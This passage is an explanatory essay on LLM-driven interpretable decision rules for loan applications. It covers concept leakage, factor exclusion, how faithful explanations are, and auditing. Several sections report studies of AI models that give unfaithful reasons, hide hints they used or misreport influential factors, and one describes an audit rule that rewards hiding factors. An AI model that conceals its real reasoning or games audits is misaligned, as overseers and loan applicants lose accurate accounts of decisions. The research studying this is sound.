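The chance of at least one error grows with the number of factors. If each reading is correct 86.3% of the time and errors are independent, the LLM would read all four factors correctly for 55% of applicants, and all seven factors on its list for the German loans correctly for 36%. Real errors probably cluster in difficult cases, so these figures are probably too low, and many errors don't change the verdict. The check didn't include any loan applications, so accuracy on them could be higher or lower.

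He and colleagues attributed 31.6% of the larger LLM's errors to misread factors. For the smallest LLM, Qwen-3-4B, they attributed 58.4% to misread factors, 27.2% to the decision rule, and 14.4% to averaging over missing values. Combining these shares with each LLM's average accuracy suggests that misreading caused errors in about 17 of every 100 decisions with Qwen-3-4B and 7 with the larger LLM, while the decision rule caused 8 or 9 with either. This estimate is rough, because the analysis used 50 errors from each dataset regardless of how many there were, but it suggests that the larger LLM does better mainly because it misreads factors less often.

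In one of the paper's examples, an executive dismisses a proposal without looking at the supporting data, and the factor is whether the decision-maker evaluated the proposal thoroughly. The small LLM answered 1 and the large one answered 0. He et al. think words such as "proposal" and "data" misled the small LLM, and they attribute 41.2% of its reading errors to such shallow matching. An auditor who sees the sentence next to the value will notice the mistake at once. Leakage is harder to catch because the value may look reasonable.

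### How extra information gets into a concept

Researchers first studied leakage in concept bottleneck models. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated it with pictures of handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They trained one network to recognise two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and a second network to tell from the first one's scores whether a digit was odd or even. But they had removed all the fours and fives from the pictures, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". Someone who knew only those values could do no better than guess, but the second network got 69% right.

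It could do this because the scores were probabilities. Suppose a nine gets a score of 0.03 for "is a four", because it looks a little like a four, and a zero gets 0.001 (both scores are invented). Both scores mean "no", but the second network can learn that 0.03 tends to go with odd digits. The first network was never trained to tell odd digits from even ones, but its scores still helped distinguish them because a graded score contains some information about the digit's shape.

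A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the task was to say whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but the model had only two of them. Those two settle the answer when they agree, but not when they disagree, so the best possible accuracy from them alone is 75%. A model that learned the concepts and the task together got more than 90% right, because its scores for the two named concepts also contained information about the third. In the same way, a trained model's score for "positive credit history" could also reflect how long the applicant has been a customer. This might improve the bank's decisions, but the name would no longer describe the score.

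Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same thing in knee x-rays. They trained models to predict arthritis severity using only one of the ten clinical concepts. A predictor given the true value of that concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. When models learned the concept and the severity together, the single value named after that concept predicted severity with an error between 0.44 and 0.50, nearly as well as all ten concepts did (0.42).

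Margeloiu and colleagues recommend training the concept scorer and the final predictor independently, so that the predictor learns from true concept values rather than the model's own scores. With this method, the errors for single concepts rose to between 0.58 and 0.79, which is about what would be expected from the information in one concept.

### A bottleneck that lets everything through

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective. It rewards a concept bottleneck model if its number for "bone spurs" predicts bone spurs, but does not penalize the model if the same number also encodes the patient's age or, in the extreme case, the entire x-ray.

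They propose a minimal concept bottleneck model, which adds such a penalty. A small extra network tries to predict each number from the true value of its concept. Whatever it can't predict must come from something else in the picture, and the penalty pushes the model to remove it. The aim is

I(Z_j ; X | C_j) = 0

where Z_j is the model's number for concept j, C_j is the true value of that concept, and X is the picture. This means that someone who already knows the true value would learn nothing more about the picture from the model's number. Joint sufficiency requires that the factors leave out nothing relevant, whereas this condition requires that each value contain nothing except its own concept.

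To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues picked details of the pictures that weren't among the concepts but that a model might use for the task. They then estimated how much of the uncertainty about those details the model's numbers removed, beyond what the true concepts already reveal. The table compares ordinary concept bottleneck models with minimal ones under the strongest penalty:

| Pictures | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, minimal | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, minimal |
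|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

With the simple objects, the penalty removes all the measured leakage and accuracy collapses, so most of the ordinary model's accuracy must have come from information outside its named concepts. With CIFAR-10, the penalty has little effect, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when the images vary a lot.

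A low leakage score can also be misleading. With a weaker penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage was only 2.5%, but accuracy was still 100%. The score covered the colours of the floor and wall, while the model's numbers evidently still contained the shape of the object, which the model had to predict. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports another misleading score, from a model that had almost no leakage because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A bank that buys a system with a low leakage score needs to know which details the test covered and whether the decision uses the factors at all.

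Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that leakage should not always be removed, because real lists of concepts are usually incomplete and a model without leakage will therefore often be inaccurate. On this view, leakage is benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when people supply the true concept values. Espinosa Zarlenga also points out that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts, whether or not it leaks.

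This is a good argument for a system that identifies birds. But if a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because of insufficient collateral, the applicant will want to know whether that was the actual reason. Leakage could make the bank's decisions more accurate while making that explanation false.

### Scores and yes-or-no values

One remedy is to round every score to yes or no, so that the second network can't distinguish 0.03 from 0.001. BIRD and IDEA do something similar when the case description settles a factor. N yes-or-no factors can pass on at most N bits of information, which is four bits in the loan example.

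Rounding concept scores to yes-or-no values reduces leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label. Models using graded scores still reached high accuracy, while those using yes-or-no values fell to about 50%, as expected. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) claims that models with yes-or-no values can't leak by definition, because they learn the concepts independently of the task.

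Mahinpei and colleagues are less optimistic. They divided a set of digit images at random, over and over, and treated the side on which an image fell as a "concept". These concepts meant nothing to a person, but a network could use them to tell even digits from odd ones:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
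| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The disagreement is partly about definitions. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* counts as leakage only the information that a predicted value contains beyond the true value, and in this experiment even the true value of a random concept contains some information about the digit. Still, the experiment shows that a list of yes-or-no factors can predict an outcome well even when the factors' names don't explain it.

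The limit of N bits is also weak protection when the decision needs only one bit. If the LLM has already produced an overall judgment of the applicant, four yes-or-no values can easily encode it. IDEA can also convey more than four bits, because when the application doesn't settle a factor, the rule's average depends on how many of the 50 completions set that factor to 1. The factor then has a graded score again.

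### When the LLM reads the whole application

In one respect, IDEA is better protected than the early concept bottleneck models. It fits its rule to the LLM's ratings of hypothetical applicants with clear values of 0 or 1, much like the independent training that Margeloiu and colleagues recommend. It doesn't use the LLM's readings of real applications for fitting, so the rule can't learn to exploit hints in them, as the second network did with the digits.

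But an LLM has already learned what a good loan applicant looks like and could answer the loan question by itself. This knowledge can affect the result even if no rule learns a hidden code, because the LLM only has to rate doubtful evidence a little more favourably for applicants it would approve.

IDEA's published prompts could allow details unrelated to a factor to affect its value. The LLM receives the entire case description each time it sets a factor, and the prompt describes one value as favourable and the other as unfavourable, so the LLM can infer which answer helps the applicant. If the evidence about collateral is borderline, fifteen years as a loyal customer could change the collateral value from 0 to 1. This is an inference from the published algorithm, as He and colleagues don't report testing whether it happens.

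Psychologists call a similar tendency in people the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone affects how their separate qualities are judged. Because of this effect, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has LLM judges assess one criterion at a time in its main tests. IDEA also asks about each factor separately. This keeps the answer about employment from directly influencing the answer about collateral, but the LLM still forms its impression from the same full application each time.

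*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) estimates the size of the effect in essay marking by measuring how strongly a marker's scores for different traits move together beyond what a statistical model of the scores predicts. The median for LLMs was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another, while the values for the two human markers were 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. The LLMs therefore seem to have a halo effect, but a smaller one than people. An earlier comparison in the same paper gave the opposite result, because the result depends heavily on how the statistical model is calibrated. Either way, a loan officer who filled in the factors by hand might not do any better.

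IDEA's completions are a subtler case. The LLM sees the whole application again when it fills in missing values, and here the formula requires it to, since P(f | case) depends on the whole case. In the earlier example of a form that left collateral blank, a 40% chance of sufficient collateral gave a result of 0.742. Suppose that a sentence about the fifteen years leads the LLM to fill in sufficient collateral in 70% of its completions instead:

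0.3 × 0.67 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.796

The applicant's fifteen years as a customer have added five percentage points that are counted as collateral. This is legitimate if long-standing customers really do own more property, but it is leakage if the fifteen years just made the LLM rate the applicant more favorably in general. The saved completions would look the same in both cases, so the bank could only tell the difference by checking how much property its customers own.

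Passing everything through plain language doesn't solve the problem either. In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) have one model describe a photograph in words and another identify the object from the description alone. They call this leakage-free by construction, because the second model never sees the picture. But they also have to delete the names of the possible answers from the descriptions, since the first model sometimes writes them down. Deleting "crested auklet" wouldn't help if the first model had recognised the bird and then described the feather such birds normally have. Similarly, a bank could forbid the LLM to write "approve" and still receive factor values that the LLM derived from a verdict it had already reached.

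### Perfect exclusion

Leakage matters most when there is something that the bank must not take into account. He and colleagues report that IDEA can exclude a factor perfectly, while an LLM that is merely told to ignore it can't. They changed one factor's value and held the others constant, both with and without the exclusion, and calculated an effect reduction ratio:

1 − (effect with exclusion / effect without exclusion)

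A factor's effect is the change in the outcome probability when the factor goes from 0 to 1. Instructing LLMs to ignore a factor reduced its effect by between 6% and 43%, depending on the LLM and the prompting method. For example, if credit history had an effect of 30 percentage points without the instruction, between 17 and 28 points would remain with it. This suggests that a bank can't rely on an instruction alone to exclude a factor from an LLM's decisions.

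IDEA's ratio was 1.00, but it would have been 1.00 on any data because of how the method excludes a factor. IDEA sets the factor's weight and all its interactions to zero, so after credit history is excluded, the formula's output can't depend on it.

He and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose probability of approval rises from 21.6% to 52.3% when they set the weight for credit history to zero. Under their formula, a factor with the value 0 adds nothing to the sum, so setting its weight to zero has no effect. If the value is 1 and the weight is positive, setting the weight to zero lowers the probability. The rise makes sense only if the rule gives this applicant's credit history a negative contribution, perhaps because it codes a poor history as 1, or if something else in the rule also changed.

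In the credit rule with published weights, "positive credit history" has a weight of 1.43. Deleting this factor would lower the €5,000 applicant's probability from 0.67 to about 0.33, ignoring interactions, because the rule would treat everyone like an applicant without a good history. To exclude credit history fairly, a bank would also have to adjust the rule's constant or refit the rule.

### What exclusion doesn't reach

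Suppose the bank excludes nationality. Its rule then has no weight for nationality, but the LLM still reads the whole application, including the applicant's nationality. If the LLM is slightly biased against foreign applicants, it might classify the same employment record as stable for a German and unstable for a Turk. Under the published weights for stable employment and its interaction with an acceptable debt ratio, this one change would lower the €5,000 applicant's probability from 0.67 to about 0.15, and the rule would still pass the exclusion test.

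Nationality can also affect the result when every factor value is correct. Someone who moved to the country three years ago will often have a shorter credit history there, so "positive credit history" is partly a proxy for nationality. This isn't leakage, because the value means exactly what its name suggests. The bank has to decide whether using such a factor is acceptable.

He and colleagues manually checked the LLM's lists of factors for bias in 300 cases from their five datasets and found none. This suggests the LLM doesn't usually write openly discriminatory factors. But if the sample was evenly spread across the datasets, only 60 of the cases were loan applications, and most of the others were questions about everyday matters, where nationality would hardly come up. He and colleagues describe the inspection as limited and recommend a separate fairness review for important decisions.

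More importantly, they inspected the factors' names, which can't reveal that a factor such as credit history is a proxy or that the LLM reads "stable employment" differently for different people. He and colleagues argue that naming every factor makes bias easier to find and remove. That is true of a factor called "nationality", but if nationality affects the decision only through how the LLM reads other factors, there is no nationality weight to remove.

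### The missing test

A direct test would change the text of the application instead of a value in the rule. The bank would copy a set of real applications, change only the nationality in each copy, and have the LLM determine all the factors for both versions. The employment record is the same in both, so "stable employment" should be too. For factors the application leaves open, the bank would compare how often the completions set them to 1 in each version. It would also need to run some unchanged applications twice to see how much the values vary by chance.

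*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a similar procedure for the halo effect. The LLM rates one attribute of an asset, then rates it again with a good or bad description of an unrelated attribute added to the prompt. If the rating rises with a good description or falls with a bad one, there is a halo effect. For the bank, the asset would be an applicant and the ratings would be factor values.

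The exclusion experiment by He and colleagues can't detect this effect because it holds constant the other factors, which are the ones that might change. Their effect reduction ratio would still be useful if the effect were measured as the difference between the final probabilities for the two versions of the text. A ratio of 1.00 would then be a real finding. Running IDEA on both versions of 100 applications would take only about an hour at the speed they report for the 8B model.

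The bank could also include a decoy factor, one with no bearing on the loan. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly reduce performance. The paper instead checks whether the concepts least related to the label predict it better than their true values would. The bank could ask the LLM whether the applicant filled in the form neatly, and describe neatness as favourable. If the LLM rated strong applicants' forms as neater than people did, its general impression of the applicants would be affecting the values.

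If the factor values did change with nationality, setting more weights to zero wouldn't fix the problem. The bank would have to remove nationality from the application before the LLM reads it. That is simple when nationality is a box on a form, but much harder when the applicant's name or school reveals it.

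## Whether the factors are the real reasons for the decision

Suppose the LLM has read the €5,000 application correctly, and nothing irrelevant influenced the factor values. The bank can then explain the 0.67 by showing the applicant the four values and the weights. This explanation seems faithful by construction, since those values and weights produced the number. The opposing view is that the real reasons lie in the judgement the LLM used to choose the factors, set their values and supply the ratings behind the weights.

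### The case for faithfulness by construction

The argument has three premises: the output depends only on the factor values, each factor measures what its name describes, and outsiders can see the rule that combines the values. If all three hold, the explanation is the procedure itself, so it can't misdescribe how the system reached its answer.

The systems described so far differ in how well they meet the conditions about the output and the rule:

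| System | Does the output depend only on factor values? | Can outsiders see the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD, IDEA | Yes | Yes |
| ANCHOR | Yes | Yes, including the hidden variables the LLM proposed |
| DeFine-BT | Yes | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues' concept layer | Yes | Yes |
| DeLLMa | No, the LLM sees the whole prompt when it ranks outcomes | Yes |
| DecisionFlow | Not reliably, because the LLM does the arithmetic | Yes, but the LLM may not follow it |
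| Chat-CBM | Yes, unless the user adds information | No |
| DeFine with an LLM | No, the LLM also receives the company's name | No |
| CREAM | No, the side-channel contributes too | Only for the named concepts |

No design guarantees that a factor's value measures what its name describes. In He and colleagues' check, the larger LLM got about one in seven factor readings wrong, and leakage can distort a value that looks reasonable. If a value is wrong in either way, "insufficient collateral lowered your score" is still true of the calculation but may be false about the applicant's property.

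The argument doesn't assume that the factors are jointly sufficient. If a bank's rule ignores an applicant's fifteen years as a customer, the rule may be inaccurate or unfair, but the bank can still explain it faithfully, and the applicant can see that those years did not affect the decision.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) recommends using models that people can understand directly for high-stakes decisions, rather than explaining opaque models separately. Rudin argues that a separate explanation will be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Rudin also argues that directly understandable models often lose little accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features.

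A bank that let an LLM decide and then used IDEA's weights to explain the decision would be doing what Rudin warns against. If the bank instead used IDEA's rule to decide, the warning wouldn't apply to the rule. But the simple models Rudin has in mind usually use recorded facts, such as a person's age or number of previous offences, whereas IDEA gets "stable employment" from an LLM, which is itself opaque.

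### Where the opaque judgement goes

In the published credit rule, stable employment has a weight of 1.82 and sufficient collateral 0.89. If an applicant asks why stable employment counts for about twice as much as collateral, the bank can answer that the LLM gave better ratings to hypothetical applicants with steady jobs. It can't say why the LLM did so, or whether something irrelevant, such as the order of the factors in the prompt, affected the ratings. If the bank had fitted the weights to its own lending records, it could at least point to the loans they were based on.

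The list of factors raises the same problem. The LLM left out the length of the customer relationship, and the rule doesn't show whether the LLM considered and rejected that factor or never considered it. The bank also can't see why the LLM gave collateral a 0.

The objection is correct that much of the judgement has only moved, but it has moved to questions that can be easier to check. A loan officer can check the paperwork for a permanent contract, but can't look up whether the bank ought to lend to the applicant. The weights are also the same for every applicant, so the bank can examine and debate them once, whereas each direct answer involves a new, hidden weighing. The gain is smallest with broad factors such as "low overall risk".

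### Faithful to IDEA or to the LLM

An explanation can be faithful to the system that made the decision without being faithful to how the LLM would have decided alone. IDEA's rule summarises the LLM's answers about hypothetical applicants described only by their factor values. Given the real application, the same LLM might approve it because of the fifteen years, or refuse it because the applicant writes badly, and IDEA's weights would explain neither decision.

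He and colleagues' results show that IDEA's decisions can differ from the LLM's own. With their largest LLM, IDEA judged 68.9% of the German loan applications correctly. The same LLM got 63.0% right when it gave a probability directly and 56.0% when it reasoned in writing first. When two methods answer the same yes-or-no questions, they must disagree on at least as many cases as the gap in their accuracy, so IDEA disagreed with the LLM's direct probabilities on at least 5.9% of applications and with its written reasoning on at least 12.9%. The actual figures could be much higher, because two methods with similar accuracy can make different mistakes.

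He et al. interpret the better accuracy as a sign that the LLM has more knowledge than its direct answers reflect. That may be true, although Dawes found that a rule fitted to a human expert's judgments can also be more accurate than the expert just because it is more consistent. Either way, the more IDEA improves on the LLM's own decisions, the more often it must differ from them, and the less anyone can learn about those decisions from its weights.

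This doesn't matter to the applicant as long as the bank really decides with IDEA, but it would matter to a regulator who studied IDEA's weights to find out whether a chatbot built on the same LLM gives fair advice about loans.

The test of ordinal consistency by He and colleagues, described earlier, might seem to show that IDEA reflects the LLM's own judgement. The LLM's ratings were consistent in 87.6% of 7,680 pairs of hypothetical cases. The rate varied from 80.8% for the smallest LLM on share prices to 94.2% for the largest on commonsense questions.

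For comparison, an LLM that picked one of the seven phrases at random would pass 57% of the time (4/7), because ties count as correct. An LLM that called every applicant "likely" to get the loan would pass every time, even though its answers would be useless. The result still suggests that the LLM's ratings mostly go in the right direction, which IDEA needs to fit a sensible rule. But both cases in each pair are hypothetical, so the test doesn't show how the LLM judges real applications. To find that out, the bank could have the LLM decide a few hundred real applications directly and count how often IDEA reaches the same verdict.

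### When an LLM reports its own reasons

The alternative is to let the LLM decide and then ask for its reasons. Early research on chain-of-thought reasoning gave grounds to doubt those reasons. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that LLMs wrote reasoning to justify answers that were biased against certain demographic groups, without mentioning the bias, according to *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* by Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues.

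In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether an LLM's answer depends on its written reasoning. They had a 175-billion-parameter LLM reason about multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, then cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake and asked for the answer again. If the answer stays the same, the LLM may have determined it before writing any reasoning.

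The results depended heavily on the task. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The LLM could answer 96% of the easiest science questions correctly without any reasoning, so it may have relied on the reasoning mainly when it needed to. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. A loan decision is probably more like the science questions than the algebra, since an LLM can give a verdict without working anything out.

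Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after the fact can still be accurate. For example, a loan officer who decides instantly may describe the reasons correctly afterwards. The test can only show that the written reasoning didn't produce the answer.

Newer reasoning models, trained to think at length before answering, do somewhat better. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared them with seven ordinary LLMs by adding cues to the prompt that could sway the answer. The ordinary LLMs rarely mentioned the cue. The reasoning models mentioned it more often, though how often varied widely by type of cue.

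Models that more often disclose what influenced their answers may still do so less than half the time. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) gave two reasoning models hints, some of them wrong, about the answers to test questions, then checked whether a model that used a hint mentioned it in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The rates were even lower for potentially harmful prompts, at 20% and 29%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*.

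Both models date from early 2025. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports higher faithfulness rates for a group of reasoning models, 69.7% overall by one automated method and 82.6% by another. The gap between the methods shows how uncertain such rates are, and neither figure is directly comparable with Anthropic's.

For a bank, the more important finding is that models often mentioned the hints in their thinking traces, the text they write before answering, but rarely in the answers themselves. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned them in 93.0% of its traces and none of its answers. Two other models did so in 97.8% of their traces but only 3.0% and 5.3% of their answers. These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search, but the gap is large. An applicant who receives only the final answer would almost never learn about such an influence, even when the LLM had mentioned it in its trace.

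*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) questions these tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint and that an LLM may mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. Its experiments use fairly small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The distinction makes sense, but it wouldn't help an applicant whose nationality had influenced the verdict. Even if income and savings did contribute, an explanation that lists only those would leave out something the applicant needs to know.

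### Asking smaller questions separately

If an overall judgement can distort an LLM's reasoning, one solution is to hide the overall question from the LLM. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets, using an LLM with the same base model as Claude 1.3.

One of the paper's questions is whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, the LLM reasons through this in a single text. In factored decomposition, it first breaks the question into subquestions, such as how big a Great Dane is and how big a kangaroo's pouch is. It then answers each subquestion in a new context that doesn't contain the original question. Finally, it sees the original question along with the answers to the subquestions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also tested an intermediate method in which the LLM writes and answers such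 subquestions in one continuous text.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to shortened reasoning (higher means more reliance on it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

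Breaking the question into parts was enough to make the LLM rely more on what it had written, as the second row shows. But it didn't protect the LLM from the user's suggestion. With all the subquestions in one context, the LLM was even more likely to give in than with ordinary reasoning. Only separate contexts reduced the effect, and they cost about four points of accuracy. (A subtler bias, in which the right answer to every worked example was "A", made little difference to any of the three methods.)

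IDEA provides only part of this protection. It queries the LLM about each factor separately but includes the whole application each time, so it is closer to the method in which all the subquestions share one context.

IDEA's last step is a formula, so a user's suggestion can't influence it at that point. In factored decomposition, the LLM sees the suggestion again when it gives its final answer, which may explain why accuracy still fell by 9.2 points.

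A bank could try to get both kinds of protection by showing the LLM only the employment record when it rates employment. But parts of an application may not make sense alone. A year without work looks different if another page mentions parental leave. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had a similar problem when the LLM sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without the original question.

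### Changing the factors an LLM names

The hint experiments look for one planted influence in free text, but a bank would rather know whether the factors an LLM names decided the case. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested this at the bank BNY by changing the factors and checking whether the decision changed.

In one task, the LLM received an invented client profile with 18 fields, such as age and financial goals, and chose one of 13 financial advisers. In the other, it rated the risk of a message to a chatbot from 1 to 5. Each message contained three or four risky passages, such as a request for illegal advice or an attempt to get round the chatbot's safety rules (a jailbreak). Each task had 100 cases. The LLM also had to pick the three most influential factors from a fixed list, and the prompt told it to consider whether changing a factor would change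 the outcome.

Pawar and colleagues gave each factor two scores, each based on three trials. Necessity is the share of trials in which the decision changed when they changed only that factor. Sufficiency is the share in which the decision stayed the same when they kept that factor and hid or removed the others. (In both tasks they left some context in place, such as the list of advisers.) They then compared these scores with the LLM's top three:

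| | Choosing an adviser | Rating a message |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the LLM's ranking and necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation between the LLM's ranking and sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| An unnamed factor was more necessary than the weakest named one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor was more sufficient than the weakest named one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the LLM always put its three factors in the right order, and random orders would average 0. Swapping two neighbouring factors gives 0.5, so an average of 0.35 is rather weak. Pawar and colleagues average over five models but count them as eight, because they tested GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 therefore makes up half of every average.

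The last two rows set a demanding standard for the adviser task because they compare the best of 15 unnamed factors with the worst of three named ones. The rates for the messages are lower partly because the messages usually left at most one factor to omit. More worryingly, the three named factors in the adviser task had an average necessity of 0.584, only slightly above the 0.561 for the three strongest unnamed ones. The LLM could have named three completely different factors and described its decision almost as well.

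The LLMs' reports were much more accurate on average than in single cases. Across all the clients, the fields that the LLMs named most often were the ones with the most effect, with a correlation of 0.90 for necessity. A bank could learn something about how an LLM generally makes decisions by asking it, but this is less useful to an applicant who wants to know what decided their own case.

In the message task, the reasons the LLMs gave were somewhat misleading even overall. They named jailbreak attempts most often, perhaps because these sound like the most serious reason, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the score more.

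More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose better factors. Without reasoning, it omitted a more sufficient factor in 76% of adviser cases, compared with 40% at the highest reasoning setting. In the message task, the rate fell from 25% to 3%. However, its ranking of the factors it named did not steadily improve.

Necessity also depends on how much the researchers change a factor. In a separate check with two models, the top-ranked factor had a necessity of 0.573 when they replaced a client's details with the most different option and 0.412 when they used a similar option. In the loan example, a job may be necessary for approval if the alternative is unemployment, but not if the alternative is a two-year contract.

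With IDEA, an auditor can calculate which factor values were necessary instead of running trials. Under the published weights, and ignoring any unpublished interactions, the €5,000 applicant's probability falls from 0.67 to about 0.15 without stable employment, 0.17 without an acceptable debt ratio and 0.33 without a good credit history. If the bank approves everyone above 0.5, all three were necessary. Like IDEA's exclusion test, though, this calculation covers only the rule, whereas Pawar and colleagues changed the input that the LLM reads.

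### How checking can distort the reports

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, had LLMs rate every factor instead of naming three. They tested five Qwen and DeepSeek models on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. The factors were the numbers in a maths problem, for example, or the paragraphs in a reading test. Each model answered the question and rated each factor's influence from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues then made three changes to each factor, one at a time, and recorded how often the answer changed. They scored each report with

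score = 1 − (1/m) Σ (p_j − D_j)²

where m is the number of factors, p_j is the model's rating for factor j, and D_j is the share of changes that altered the answer. A perfect report scores 1.

| Benchmark | Average score |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 0.965 |
| HotpotQA (questions about several paragraphs) | 0.783 |
| BBQ (questions about social bias) | 0.709 |
| StrategyQA (commonsense questions with a list of facts) | 0.458 |

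These scores look better than they are. A report that rated every factor 0.5 would score at least 0.75 on any question, because no squared difference could exceed 0.25. The models scored below 0.75 on BBQ and StrategyQA, and only slightly above it on HotpotQA. The maths score is high partly because changing a number in a maths problem usually changes the answer, which makes the task easy to report on.

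In one BBQ question, Helen does badly on the maths part of a job interview and John does well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that John is good at maths and rated gender 0, but its answer changed when Zhang and colleagues changed the genders. This looks like a hidden bias, unless the change also gave Helen the good result, in which case a different answer would be correct.

The method may also explain some of the other low scores. Zhang and colleagues compare answers by exact wording after some tidying up. In a HotpotQA example, a model answered "Not provided in the text", and its answer changed no matter which of the ten paragraphs they altered. They take this as evidence that the model misunderstood what its answer depended on, but the model may just have phrased the same non-answer differently.

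Changing one factor at a time also misses the effect of overlapping factors, such as a steady job and a regular salary, because either can support the decision without the other. An LLM that reasonably rated both as important would get a low score. This could help explain the StrategyQA result, because that test removes one fact and leaves the others.

The paper mainly examines audits in which the auditor doesn't have the resources to test every factor. Zhang and colleagues show that testing only the factors an LLM reports as important rewards the LLM for leaving factors out of its report.

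Suppose that changing "stable employment" would alter the verdict exactly half the time, and that the LLM honestly rates it 0.5. With three changes, the auditor can only measure 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the honest report always loses some points. The average loss from checking a factor is

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

where Δ is the factor's true influence and n is the number of changes. With p = Δ = 0.5 and n = 3, the loss is 0.083. If the LLM rates the factor 0 instead, the auditor doesn't check it and the LLM loses nothing.

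A simulated agent that always maximised its score hid 36.9% of the factors when the auditor chose checks in this way. A bonus for each factor reported and checked led the agent to exaggerate factors that had no effect instead. When the auditor's choice didn't depend on the report, the agent always reported truthfully. Reserving 10% of the budget for such independent checks made about 98% of its reports truthful.

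The agent's behaviour follows from the formula, so it's weak evidence about real LLMs. The five models almost always chose the report with the highest reward when the prompt listed the reward for each option, but they adapted much less when they had to work out the rewards from a description of the auditor's method. Current LLMs therefore don't seem to hide factors spontaneously for this reason, but training an LLM on such scores might teach it to.

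IDEA avoids this problem because it never asks the LLM which factors mattered. But an auditor who tested only the factors in IDEA's rule would make a similar mistake, because they would never test nationality. The auditor should follow Zhang and colleagues' advice and reserve some checks for details that supposedly don't affect the decision.

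## What an auditor can check, contest and change

An auditor may want to trace a loan decision to its factor values, recompute it, compare it with another decision, contest a value, look for a pattern of errors across many cases, or change a weight. A factor record makes all of these tasks easier, some much more than others.

### Auditing the €5,000 loan

Tracing means going from the 0.67 back to the four factor values, and from each value back to the application. IDEA helps with the second step because its prompt asks the LLM for a brief reason with every value. The 0 for collateral might come with the note "the applicant lists no property". But the LLM writes these notes, and its explanations can be unfaithful. It would be safer for the bank to store the passage each value is based on, so the auditor can compare the two.

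To recompute the decision, the auditor needs the whole rule. He and colleagues publish four weights and one interaction from their credit rule but not the constant, so nobody can get 0.67 from the paper alone. If the rule has no other terms, the constant must be about −4.83, because

−4.83 + 1.82 + 1.67 + 1.43 + 0.62 = 0.71

and log-odds of 0.71 correspond to a probability of 0.67. (The first three weights are for employment, debt and credit history, and 0.62 is the interaction between employment and debt.) If the auditor gets the same result as the bank, the bank applied its rule correctly. The applicant may still own property that the LLM missed.

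A second applicant has stable employment, a good credit history and enough collateral, but too much debt. The same rule gives this applicant log-odds of −0.69 and a probability of 0.33. The acceptable debt ratio adds 2.29 to the first applicant's log-odds, including the interaction, and the collateral adds 0.89 to the second's. The difference of 1.40, which nobody could work out from two paragraphs of prose, accounts for the whole gap between their log-odds.

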